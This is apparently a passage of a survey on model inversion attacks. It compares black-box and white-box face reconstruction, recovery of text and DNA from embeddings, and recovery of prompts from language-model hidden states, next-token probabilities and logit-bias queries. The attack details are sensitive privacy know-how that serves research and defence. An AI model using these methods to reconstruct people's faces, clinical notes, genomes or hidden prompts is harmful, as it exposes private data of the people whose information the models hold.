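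The agent reached 80.4% attack accuracy on a ResNet-152 trained on images of 1,000 people from CelebA. With the same generator, boundary repulsion reached 72.9% using only labels, Mirror's genetic search reached 57.0%, and the white-box attack GMI reached 30.0%. KED-MI, a later white-box attack that also uses the target model to train its own generator, reached 76.5%.

Here too, the search method can matter more than the amount of access. When Han and colleagues changed only the agent's learning algorithm, accuracy on another CelebA network rose from 38.0% with an older algorithm to 79.3% with the one they adopted. More searching doesn't always improve accuracy. On a dataset of 50 people, it peaked after 25,000 attempts and then fell, which they attribute to overfitting. *PPO-MI* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with a different algorithm intended to save queries.

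### Learning the way back from outputs to images

An attacker can also train an inverse network, which takes the target model's output and returns an image. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, query the target model $T$ with public images $a$ and train the inverse network $H$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_a\,\big\|H\big(\mathrm{trunc}_m(T(a))\big)-a\big\|^2$$

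Truncation keeps the $m$ largest confidence values and sets the rest to zero, so $H$ is trained on the same kind of truncated vectors that the attacker will later observe. To reconstruct a class, the attacker trains $H$ on vectors that contain only the predicted label, then inputs the target person's label.

Yang and colleagues tried this on a classifier for 530 people from FaceScrub, using CelebA photographs of other people as public data. They judged the results by eye. Given the 10 largest confidence values, the inverse network reconstructed a face in profile as a frontal view. Given 100 values, it recovered the profile, so the smaller values evidently carry information about pose that the top 10 do not.

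The public images used to train an inverse network have to share features with the private ones. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained on five digits could reconstruct the other five fairly accurately, but one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles did much worse.

The method is less suited to class reconstruction. Many different public faces receive the same label, and the network minimises squared error by returning their average, which is a blurred face. In Han and colleagues' tests on CelebA, the method's attack accuracy was only 4.1% to 11.1%.

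*GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) uses no public images. It trains a surrogate model and a generator together, both from scratch. At each step, it queries the target model with 64 generated images and 64 images of noise, and the surrogate learns to imitate the target's outputs. The generator then learns to produce images that the surrogate assigns to the wanted class. An attack on one class takes about 320,000 queries on average.

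Thirteen people tried to name the digits that GAMIN reconstructed from five handwritten-digit classifiers. They were right 55.3% of the time for a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, but only 20.7% for the most complex convolutional network. For that network, GAMIN's surrogate model had classified every generated image as the target digit.

A surrogate can therefore assign high confidence to an image that means nothing to people. Aïvodji and colleagues measured how well the surrogate imitated the target model on random noise, which is little guide to how it behaves on digits. Nguyen and colleagues' later label-only attack also trains a surrogate and a generator together, but it uses public faces and works on much larger networks. GAMIN's failures are thus weak evidence that complex models are safe from query-based attacks.

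### Comparisons on the same target

In *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* (2023), Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos found that black-box results were in some cases comparable to published white-box ones. They attacked a convolutional network trained on the same 40 people that Fredrikson and colleagues used in 2015, and repeated the line-up test with 22 participants. Their generator, trained on CelebA, had a latent code of 20 numbers. Estimating the full gradient for a code this short would take only 21 queries, although they used other search methods.

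Participants answered correctly 73.33% of the time overall, and up to 77.77% of the time when the person was in the line-up. A hill-climbing search that adapts its step sizes reached 71.42% with only 230 queries per person. Even picking the best of 20,000 random faces, with no further search, gave 55.55%.

Dionysiou and colleagues compared these results with figures from the 2015 paper, whose attack had no generator, instead of running a white-box attack on their own network. Their result suggests that a generator can make up for missing gradients on a small problem, but they did not measure how much gradients add when both attackers have a generator.

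They did compare two black-box methods directly, with the same target and public data. Their searches reached 61% attack accuracy, compared with 53% for Yang and colleagues' inverse network. Attacking all 40 people took 10,000 queries with their most effective search and 244,306 with the inverse network.

Li and colleagues provide a better test of what gradients add. They ran white-box and black-box attacks on six face recognition networks that anyone can download, each trained on images of 2,622 to 10,575 people. They also introduced SMILE, a black-box attack that combines a surrogate with a short search.

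SMILE addresses a problem that Nguyen and colleagues also met: a surrogate sees too few examples of many private people. When Li and colleagues showed 20,000 generated faces to a network that recognises 8,631 people, it assigned no faces to 65.9% of those people. Doubling the number of faces barely helped, because most of the new ones went to people who already had many.

SMILE instead gets more information from 2,500 faces by using the target model's confidence vectors, which show how much each face resembles people other than the one the model names. The attacker takes a face recognition network trained on other people and retrains only its last layers to match these vectors, giving more weight to faces labelled as people the target rarely predicts. The attacker then runs the white-box Mirror attack on this surrogate and improves the result with 1,000 queries to the real target.

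The table shows attack accuracy with a generator trained on FFHQ. The ranges for SMILE cover surrogates with different architectures.

| Target model (training data) | Plug-and-Play, white-box | Mirror, white-box | Mirror, black-box | Reinforcement learning, black-box | SMILE, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (VGGFace) | 100% | 93.88% | 59.18% | 67.35% | 72.79–80.95% |
| ResNet50 (VGGFace2) | 97.96% | 81.63% | 44.90% | 63.27% | 68.71–74.15% |
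| InceptionV1 (VGGFace2) | 100% | 81.63% | 55.10% | 71.43% | 79.59–89.80% |
| InceptionV1 (CASIA) | 85.71% | 77.55% | 46.94% | 53.06% | 49.36–64.63% |
| SphereFace (CASIA) | 59.18% | 73.47% | 22.45% | 16.33% | 38.39–58.50% |

The two Mirror columns come closest to isolating the value of white-box access, since both versions use the same generator and the same number of trial images. Li and colleagues ran both versions on six networks with two sources of public data. The white-box version was more accurate in all twelve comparisons, by 20 to 51 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues found the black-box version more accurate, but Li and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it holds across several networks.

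With the FFHQ generator, the best black-box attack on each network was 10 to 24 points behind the best white-box attack. With a generator trained on CelebA, which is less varied, the gap ranged from 10 to 56 points. Against ResNet50, the white-box attack Plug-and-Play still reached 100% with the CelebA generator, while the best result for SMILE, a black-box attack, fell from 74.15% to 44.22%. Gradients probably help most when few of the generator's random faces resemble the target, because an attacker without gradients then has no good starting point.

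These gaps are approximate. The percentages correspond to about 49 people per test, and choosing SMILE's best surrogate after seeing the results makes the black-box attacks look stronger. The evaluator also gave high scores to some badly distorted images from the reinforcement-learning attack.

SMILE's clearest advantage is its low cost. Attacking 50 people takes 52,500 queries, compared with 1.1 million for black-box Mirror and 4 million for reinforcement learning. At $0.001 a query, the attacks cost about $53, $1,100 and $4,000 respectively.

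### Knowing the architecture but not the weights

An architecture without its trained weights contains no information about the people in the training data. It can still help an attacker with query access, because it shows what kind of function to fit to the model's answers.

For a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, this is enough to recover everything that matters. If class $c$ has weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, the confidence values for an input $x$ satisfy

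$$\log\frac{y_c}{y_1} = (w_c-w_1)\cdot x + (b_c-b_1)$$

The attacker knows $x$ and the left-hand side, so each query gives one linear equation per class. An input with $d$ values leaves $d+1$ unknowns per class, so $d+1$ suitable queries determine them all. For a 64 by 64 greyscale image, this takes 4,097 queries, provided the confidence values are exact. The solution gives only differences between weights, but softmax depends only on those differences, so the attacker has an exact copy of the model and can compute its gradients.

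Aïvodji and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that copies a face recognition model in a similar way, using about 41,000 queries, and then inverts the copy. Its results were similar to those of the 2015 attack and took a fraction of the resources. When Aïvodji and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied the attack to a convolutional network. In a deep network, the unknown weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so the equations are no longer linear, and attackers usually train an approximate surrogate instead.

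Matching the target's architecture seems to matter much less for such a surrogate. When Li and colleagues attacked the InceptionV1 network trained on CASIA, an InceptionV1 surrogate reached 58.50%, while surrogates with five other architectures ranged from 49.36% to 64.63%. In their attack on the InceptionV1 network trained on VGGFace2, an InceptionV1 surrogate did better than an EfficientNet one with the FFHQ generator (89.80% against 79.59%) but worse with the CelebA generator (41.50% against 50.34%).

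In both VGGFace2 tests, the matching surrogate was about twice as accurate as the EfficientNet at recognising the private people, so a better copy doesn't always give a better attack. The surrogates were also pretrained differently, so the effect of architecture alone could be somewhat larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

### What more queries can't replace

An attacker with unlimited queries and exact confidence values can estimate gradients as closely as needed. Access to the logits adds little, because the logarithm of each confidence value equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Yang and colleagues use this fact to recover logits from probabilities.

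Other advantages do require the parameters. Only someone who runs the model can switch off its neurons during an attack, as An and colleagues do. Many networks also store the average and spread of their internal signals during training, and an attack called DeepInversion adjusts an image until the signals it produces match these statistics. An and colleagues found that this put facial features in the wrong places and produced overlapping faces, so the stored statistics are a poor substitute for a generator. Some attacks also reconstruct training examples from the weights alone.

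White-box attackers can also work unobserved. A black-box attacker sends the service thousands of similar faces, and Li and colleagues note that a provider could easily detect this and cut the attacker off.

White-box access doesn't guarantee usable gradients. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) found that gradients were zero or unavailable in models that store numbers at low precision, but query-based attacks still worked.

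Newer black-box attacks also use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Liu and Zhu describe an attack that trains one on the target's predicted labels to reconstruct classes. *DiffMI* (2025) searches the latent codes of a ready-made diffusion model, with either white-box or black-box access. It targets systems that compare faces by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing each face, so its results can't be compared with the attack accuracies for classifiers. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) searches combinations of eigenfaces, the main patterns by which face photographs differ, without using gradients.

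For classifiers, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks is widest when the target model has a defence. Li and colleagues tested eight defended models, all trained on VGGFace2. The white-box attack Plug-and-Play reached between 34.69% and 93.88%, while the black-box attack SMILE reached between 6.12% and 30.61%. On one model, trained to limit how much its outputs reveal about its inputs, Plug-and-Play reached 83.67% and SMILE 6.12%. Judged by the black-box result alone, this defence would seem to remove nearly all the information about people's faces, but an attacker with the parameters could still recover most of the faces by the same measure.

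## What can be recovered from embeddings, hidden layers and next-token probabilities?

Suppose a hospital wants to search its notes by meaning. An embedding model turns each note into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, and the hospital stores these lists with an outside company. Someone who copies the database will want to recover the notes from their embeddings, and may not care about the embedding model's training data. An attacker can also try to recover the text given to a language model from the model's internal states or its next-word probabilities.

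### Why a vector can identify its input

A class label holds only a few bits of information, but an embedding can hold thousands. GTR-base, an openly available text-embedding model, returns 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. A text of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most 480 bits, and a DNA sequence of 100 nucleotides needs 200. These embeddings are therefore large enough to give every such input a different vector.

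Even if a vector has enough room to encode the input, a network could still send many inputs to the same vector. Training pushes a classifier towards this by rewarding the same answer for every photograph of the same person. An embedding model learns to place texts with similar meanings close together, but their vectors can still differ. "I arrive on Tuesday" and "I arrive on Thursday" get neighbouring vectors, and an attacker who can read the small difference between them learns the day.

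### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat the problem as a search for the text whose embedding points in the same direction as the stolen one:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos\big(\phi(x), e\big)$$

Here $e$ is the stolen embedding and $\phi$ the embedding model. Nobody can try every text, so Vec2Text trains two networks to guess it. The first turns $e$ into a draft. The attacker embeds the draft by querying $\phi$, and the second network writes a corrected text from the draft, its embedding, $e$ and the difference between the two embeddings. The attacker repeats the correction many times. This requires query access to $\phi$ and a large set of example texts, but not $\phi$'s parameters or gradients.

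When an attack reconstructed 32-token Wikipedia passages from their GTR-base embeddings, its first draft was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and keeping several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92.0%. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the first drafts failed because the attack was weak, not because the embeddings lacked the information.

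Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which returns 1,536 numbers, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. Even the longer texts need only about 1,200 bits, far fewer than the vector can hold, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the drop. Partial recovery can also do harm. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names in embedded clinical notes, though it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. The names were invented, and other researchers had inserted them into the notes.

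In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They allowed five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate.

| Embedding model | Numbers per vector | Exact recovery, general instructions | Exact recovery, health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 24.5% | 47.4% |
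| Mistral mistral-embed | 1,024 | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base | 768 | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Recovery rises with the length of the vector, but the three models also differ in many other ways. The health-related texts are prompts, such as questions about symptoms, and their repetitive wording may make them easier to guess than real medical records. Recovery from GTR-base was 92% in the earlier study and less than 15% in the later one, even though the later study's texts were mostly shorter. The later attack ran for fewer rounds, and its networks were trained on a different kind of text from the kind they were tested on.

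*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer methods that need less preparation. In ALGEN, from 2025, the attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from their own model, then uses a few leaked embeddings to fit a linear map from the victim's embedding space to their own. Zero2Text, from 2026, requires no training in advance. A ready-made language model proposes sentences, and the attacker learns to score them during the attack by querying the victim's embedding model.

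### Adding noise to embeddings

A database owner can add random noise to each vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that lowered search quality by only about 2% while cutting their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, but their attack did not account for the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attacker who trains a network to remove the noise, using only noisy embeddings, then inverts the cleaned vectors. Its results challenge the assumption that simple Gaussian noise is enough protection.

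*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tests a defence in which the encoder averages each group of four tokens into one vector and adds noise. An attack that searched for text with matching vectors recovered no meaningful wording. The paper attributes this to the averaging, which is doubtful because one vector for every four tokens leaves more numbers per word than one vector for a whole passage, and Vec2Text can often invert the latter. The attack may have failed more because of the noise, or because it was not trained on such vectors.

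### DNA sequences and averaged embeddings

Research groups also share embeddings of DNA instead of the sequences. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Ouaari, Kreuer and Pfeifer (2026) attacked three models trained on large collections of genomes: DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2). Each model splits a sequence into tokens of one or more nucleotides and computes a vector for each token.

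If the owner shares all the token vectors in order, the attacker can decode them one by one. In the first version of the study, a small network did this for sequences of 100 nucleotides and got more than 98% of nucleotides right for every model. It recovered about 99% of sequences without error for NTv2 and about 80% for the other two models.

Many owners share only the average, $e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{(j)}$, where $e^{(j)}$ is the vector of the $j$th of $n$ tokens. Averaging discards the order of the vectors, but some information about order survives because each vector depends on the surrounding sequence. For the revised version, Ouaari and colleagues trained one decoder per model on millions of stretches of the human reference genome and tested it on unseen stretches. Similarity here is $1 - d/L$, where $d$ is the number of single-letter edits needed to correct the reconstruction and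 $L$ is the length of the longer sequence. Random guessing scores 0.34 to 0.44.

| Length in nucleotides | DNABERT-2: similarity (exact) | Evo 2: similarity (exact) | NTv2: similarity (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.558 (5.5%) | 0.669 (0.6%) | 0.983 (88.0%) |
| 25 | 0.528 (0.2%) | 0.997 (96.2%) | 0.979 (71.1%) |
| 50 | 0.520 (0.1%) | 0.929 (31.8%) | 0.875 (17.5%) |
| 100 | 0.508 (0.0%) | 0.665 (1.6%) | 0.675 (4.2%) |

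Longer nucleotide sequences are mostly harder to recover, as is true of text. Evo 2's poor result at 10 nucleotides is an exception, and Ouaari and colleagues suspect that the artificial padding at the start of its input dominates very short sequences.

The revised version also withdraws two explanations. The first version attributed DNABERT-2's resistance to its variable-length tokens, but the revised version says the models differ in too many ways to single out the tokens. The first version also held that attacks succeed when similar sequences have similar embeddings. In the revised version, the correlation between sequence similarity and embedding similarity does not consistently predict how the attacks' success ranks across models and lengths.

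A weak reconstruction can still identify someone. Ouaari and colleagues reconstructed stretches of 25 nucleotides from places where people's genomes often differ, and matched them against 1,000 known genomes. When the attacker knew where each stretch came from, 32 stretches were enough to pick the right person at least 99% of the time for Evo 2 and NTv2. Reaching that accuracy for DNABERT-2 took 256 stretches. Almost none of its 25-nucleotide reconstructions are exact, but the small amount of information in each one adds up over many stretches.

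### Do two prompts ever share a hidden state?

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, called its hidden state, which every layer updates using the states of earlier tokens. Some of the operations in these updates discard information on their own. Normalisation, for example, gives the same result when every entry of a vector is doubled. It therefore seemed that different prompts could end in the same state.

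Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts have different final-layer states at their last tokens. This makes the mapping from prompts to these states injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers standard transformers that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, that the model's components are real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness), and that training consists of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

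The proof fixes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the weights $\theta$ as the variable:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

where $r$ is the last token's final state. Because $h$ is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the former by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptional sets together are still too thin to hit. A gradient step can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but can't squash it onto such a set, so the property survives training.

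Someone can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words identical input vectors. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Llama-3.1-8B has states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Stored at 16 bits per number, a state can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, fewer than the number of possible 3,900-token prompts, so some prompts of that length must share a state. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, however, and when Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of real prompts on each of several models, they found no two with the same state.

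### Unique, computable and stable

Even when only one input could have produced an output, that input may still be impossible to find. A cryptographic hash is, for practical purposes, unique to its document, but nobody can work back from the hash to the document. For language models, Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last state alone.

To recover a prompt, the SIPIT algorithm needs the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer. The first token's state depends only on that token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state. The second token's state depends only on the first two tokens, so once the first is known, the attacker can find the second in the same way, and then each later token in turn. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. For a 20-token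 prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the search takes at most about a million trials, compared with some $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to search for a whole prompt at once, recovered nothing in an hour and 42 minutes, although the answer was unique.

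SIPIT is certain to succeed only while the error in the observed state is below $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. Injectivity guarantees that $\Delta$ is above zero, but not that $\Delta/2$ is larger than the error caused by rounding or deliberate noise. Still, SIPIT recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

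An input can have a unique embedding and still be hard to recover from it. Ouaari and colleagues found no two identical averaged embeddings in samples of 2,000 sequences for any of the three DNA models, but their decoder recovered almost nothing exactly from DNABERT-2. For this reason, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a practical definition, under which a model is invertible if someone can actually find an inverse function.

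### How recovery changes with depth

Some services split a language model between machines, so that one party computes the early layers and passes the hidden states to another. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) argues that handing over only deep states does not protect the user, because later layers do not destroy the details of the input. The paper reports inverting the internal states of models with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts of up to 4,112 tokens.

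*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared six layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and found that both the gist and the details of a text were generally easier to recover from middle and late layers than from early ones. This is probably because a token's state accumulates information about the rest of the text as it passes through the layers. For some kinds of text, recovery levelled off or fluctuated after the middle layers, so no single layer was always best. SIPIT doesn't depend on this accumulation because it uses every token's state, and it was only slightly slower at deeper layers.

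The effect of layer depth differed between the DNA models. For averaged embeddings of 25 nucleotides, similarity for DNABERT-2 fell steadily from 0.718 at layer 3 to 0.496 at layer 12. For NTv2, it was highest at layer 15, at 0.957, among the four layers tested. For Evo 2, it rose to 0.729 at block 26, then fell to 0.371 at block 31, no better than random guessing. Ouaari and colleagues don't conclude that block 31 has lost the sequence, because the decoder there also got the lengths of longer sequences badly wrong, and each decoder had only a fixed amount of training.

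### How probabilities encode the prompt

A language model turns the last token's final state $h$, a vector of $D$ numbers, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each token $i$ has a fixed vector $w_i$ and the logit $w_i \cdot h$. As with the softmax classifier that an attacker can copy from its answers, the ratio of any two probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ gives a linear equation:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

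The unknown is now the state $h$, which $D$ suitable equations determine. An attacker who doesn't know the vectors $w_i$ still obtains a fixed linear transformation of $h$, which gives a network trained on it the same information. Since $h$ almost surely identifies the prompt, the full list of probabilities does too.

Much of this information is in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose. The next word may well be "the" after a prompt about fishing or one about music, but "trout" will be slightly more likely after the fishing prompt and "violin" after the music prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the predictions. When the replaced word was far back in the text, the probabilities of likely tokens barely changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

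They then trained a network on about two million prompts to map probabilities back to text. It recovered 26.6% of new prompts exactly from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B gives for a single next token, and 23.4% from those of the chat version. When it made mistakes, it often kept the form of the prompt but changed the names. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

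Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, apply the linear equations directly. Their method, PILS, uses the probabilities of only $D + 100$ randomly chosen tokens, about 4,200 for Llama 2 7B. Because each prediction takes so few numbers, PILS can include the predictions for many successive tokens of the model's reply.

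The table gives exact-recovery results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The O2P method uses only generated text. The instruction prompts resemble those used to train the inverting networks, while the code and dialogue prompts come from other sources.

| What the attacker uses | Instructions | Code prompts | Dialogue prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generated text | 0.0% | – | – |
| Generated text (O2P) | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
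| All 32,000 probabilities, one token (2023 method) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| About 4,200 probabilities, one token (PILS) | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| About 4,200 probabilities, each of 64 tokens (PILS) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Longer replies make the prompt easier to recover, but in theory they add no information about it. Nazir and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable token, so the prompt determines the whole reply. If the first state already identifies the prompt, the other 63 can add nothing new. They still help because the model tends to repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt as it replies.

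PILS recovered only 32.6% of the instructions given to Llama 3 Instruct when reading 32 tokens of each reply, and it did much worse on system messages, the hidden instructions that a service puts before a conversation. An inverting network also transfers poorly to other models. One trained on Llama 2 did worse on Mistral 7B than the text-only method, probably because it had learned details specific to Llama 2's states.

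### What shortened lists and plain text hide

When Morris and colleagues kept only the $k$ largest probabilities, recovery was poor until $k$ approached the whole vocabulary. PILS does as well on instructions with about 13% of the probabilities, so the earlier result was probably due more to a network designed for complete lists than to missing information. A very short list does lose information, though, since the five largest probabilities give only four equations for the 4,096 unknowns in Llama 2 7B's hidden state.

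If a service doesn't return every next-token probability, an attacker may be able to recover the missing ones. Some services let users add a constant (a logit bias) to any token's logit. The smallest constant that makes a token the most likely equals the gap between its logit and the highest one. The attacker can find this constant by binary search, much as label-only attackers locate a decision boundary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2023 method needs 100,277 probabilities per prompt, while PILS needs about 4,600 for each token of the reply it uses. A service can block this attack by no longer letting users set a logit bias.

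Text alone still reveals a good deal. On code prompts, O2P outperforms inversion from the full probabilities for one token, presumably because a long reply repeats more of the prompt than can easily be read from a single prediction. According to *PTP* (2026), which proposes another reconstruction method, O2P needs several responses to the same hidden prompt and mostly recovers the meaning rather than the exact words. An attacker can sometimes recover the prompt by asking the model for it. The most effective of 20 handwritten requests got the base version of Llama 2, which has had no chat training, to repeat 64.5% of the dialogue prompts exactly, compared with 35.4% for PILS. None of the requests recovered a prompt exactly from the chat version.

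### A recovered prompt is not training data

All these attacks recover something a user has just given the model. The prompt may contain a patient's name that appears nowhere in the training data, so recovering it doesn't show that the model has memorised anything. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem holds even for random starting weights. An untrained network therefore also gives different prompts different states, and an attacker with the weights and those states can recover the prompts.

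Training could still affect how easy recovery is, but the DNA results can't show how much, because the test sequences came from the human reference genome, which is part of NTv2's training data.

The distinction also matters in law. In a 2024 paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns the texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this argument concerns the weights, and that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' exact words. Whether training examples can be recovered from the weights depends on what the network memorised.

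## Why does an output that depends strongly on an input reveal it?

If a gene strongly affects how much of a drug a patient needs, the patient's dose is evidence about which variant of the gene they have. A model that predicts doses captures how strong the effect is, so anyone who has the model and knows the dose can infer the likely variant. This works even if the model has memorised nothing about the patient.

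### Working back from a dose to a gene

Warfarin is hard to prescribe because the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A research consortium used patient records from nine countries to build a linear regression that predicts a patient's stable dose from a weighted sum of age, height, weight, race, other medicines and the two genes. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) trained such a model on 2,644 of these patients and tried to infer their genes from it.

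Their attacker knows the patient's actual dose $y$, some or all of the patient's other features, how common each value of each feature is, and the typical size of the model's errors. The attacker tries each possible variant $t$, as in the marriage survey, but here other features may be missing too. The attacker therefore adds up the results for every record $x$ that fits the known features, and picks

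$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \sum_{x:\,x_{\text{gene}}=t} \pi\big(y, f(x)\big)\prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here $p_i(x_i)$ is the share of patients with the value $x_i$ for feature $i$, and $\pi(y, f(x))$ is the probability that the true dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(x)$. For a linear regression, $\pi$ is a bell curve around the prediction, and its width is the model's standard error, which researchers often publish with the model.

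Suppose an attacker knows every input to a warfarin dosing model except the patient's VKORC1 variant, and the model predicts 21, 29 or 40 mg a week for the three possible variants. The patient takes 38 mg, and the model's standard error is 8 mg. If the variants are equally common, their probabilities given that dose are 7%, 33% and 60%, so the attacker picks the third. If the three predictions had been only 1 mg apart, the dose would have revealed almost nothing about the variant.

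On the real data, the attack identified the VKORC1 variant for about 58% of patients. Always guessing the most common variant would have been right for 36%. A regression trained on patients' actual genes to predict the variant directly was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack.

The 36% baseline is rather weak. If the variants are more common in some populations than in others, someone who knew those frequencies could use the patient's race to make a better guess without the model.

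For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right for 75% of patients. The regression trained to predict this gene directly did no better. Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that linear models predict CYP2C9 poorly. The high baseline is also hard to beat, because a patient's dose has to be strong evidence for a rarer variant to outweigh the three-to-one odds against it.

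### Counting only what the model adds

In 2016, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, proposed a definition that separates the model's contribution from what the attacker could have guessed anyway. It compares two worlds. In one, an adversary $A$ receives some information about a randomly chosen person from the training set, can query the model $f$, and guesses a secret. In the other, a simulator $A^*$ makes the same guess without the model. The adversary's advantage is

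$$\Big|\Pr\big[A^{f}(\text{information}) = \text{secret}\big] - \Pr\big[A^*(\text{information}) = \text{secret}\big]\Big|$$

The model's leakage is at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every adversary, some simulator comes within $\varepsilon$ of the adversary's success rate. The definition doesn't limit the computing power of either the adversary or the simulator.

The result depends on what information the simulator receives. When Wu and colleagues apply the definition to warfarin, they give the patient's dose to the adversary but not to the simulator, so the advantage includes anything a pharmacist could infer from the dose alone. An earlier version by Fredrikson (2015), in *Understanding Privacy in the Era of “Privacy is Dead”*, gives the dose to both.

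Fredrikson illustrates this with a model whose output is always the opposite of a hidden bit. The adversary recovers the bit every time. The simulator also gets the output, but otherwise has only the frequency of each value, so it is right half the time and the adversary's advantage is 1/2. If the rule linking the bit to the output were in every textbook, a simulator given that rule would also be right every time, and the advantage would be zero.

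### Influence

Wu and colleagues obtain exact results for models in which every feature and the output are either yes or no. The influence of feature $i$ is the probability that flipping it changes the output:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr_x\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

where $x$ is a random record in which every combination of answers is equally likely, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same record with feature $i$ flipped.

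Suppose the attacker knows the output and every feature except $i$. The attacker runs the model twice, once with each possible value of the hidden feature. With probability $\mathrm{Inf}_i$, the two outputs differ, and the value that gives the observed output must be the true one. Otherwise the outputs are the same, so the observed output is no help and the attacker has to toss a coin. The probability of success is therefore

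$$\mathrm{Inf}_i + \tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{Inf}_i) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Inf}_i$$

No attacker can do better, because the coin toss happens only when both values fit the evidence equally well. The table shows the formula's results for a few simple models.

| The model's output | Influence of the hidden feature | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the hidden feature | 1 | 100% |
| The majority answer among three features | 1/2 | 75% |
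| Whether the number of yes answers is odd (parity) | 1 | 100% |
| Yes only if all ten features are yes | 1/512 | 50.1% |

In a majority vote of three features, the hidden feature affects the output only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. In parity, flipping any feature changes the output.

Parity also shows that an input can influence an output without being correlated with it. The output is odd for half of the people whose hidden answer is yes and half of those whose hidden answer is no, so the output alone reveals nothing about that answer. An attacker who also knows the other features can work out the answer exactly.

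Influence is an average, so low influence doesn't protect everyone. In the model that requires ten yes answers, each feature has almost no influence, but the model returns yes for one person in 1,024, which reveals all ten of that person's answers.

The formula assumes that the hidden feature is equally likely to be yes or no. If 75% of people share one value, an attacker can be right 75% of the time without the model by always guessing that value. With an influence of 1/2, the same reasoning gives a success rate of 87.5%, so the model adds 12.5 percentage points instead of the 25 it adds when both values are equally likely.

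Wu and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on the training method or data, since influence is a property of the function the trained model computes. Influence differs from predictive power, which measures how much a feature improves the model's accuracy. For models with continuous inputs and outputs, gradients measure a similar kind of sensitivity.

The converse holds too: the smoothing defence of Jin and colleagues hides a feature by making the label insensitive to small changes in it.

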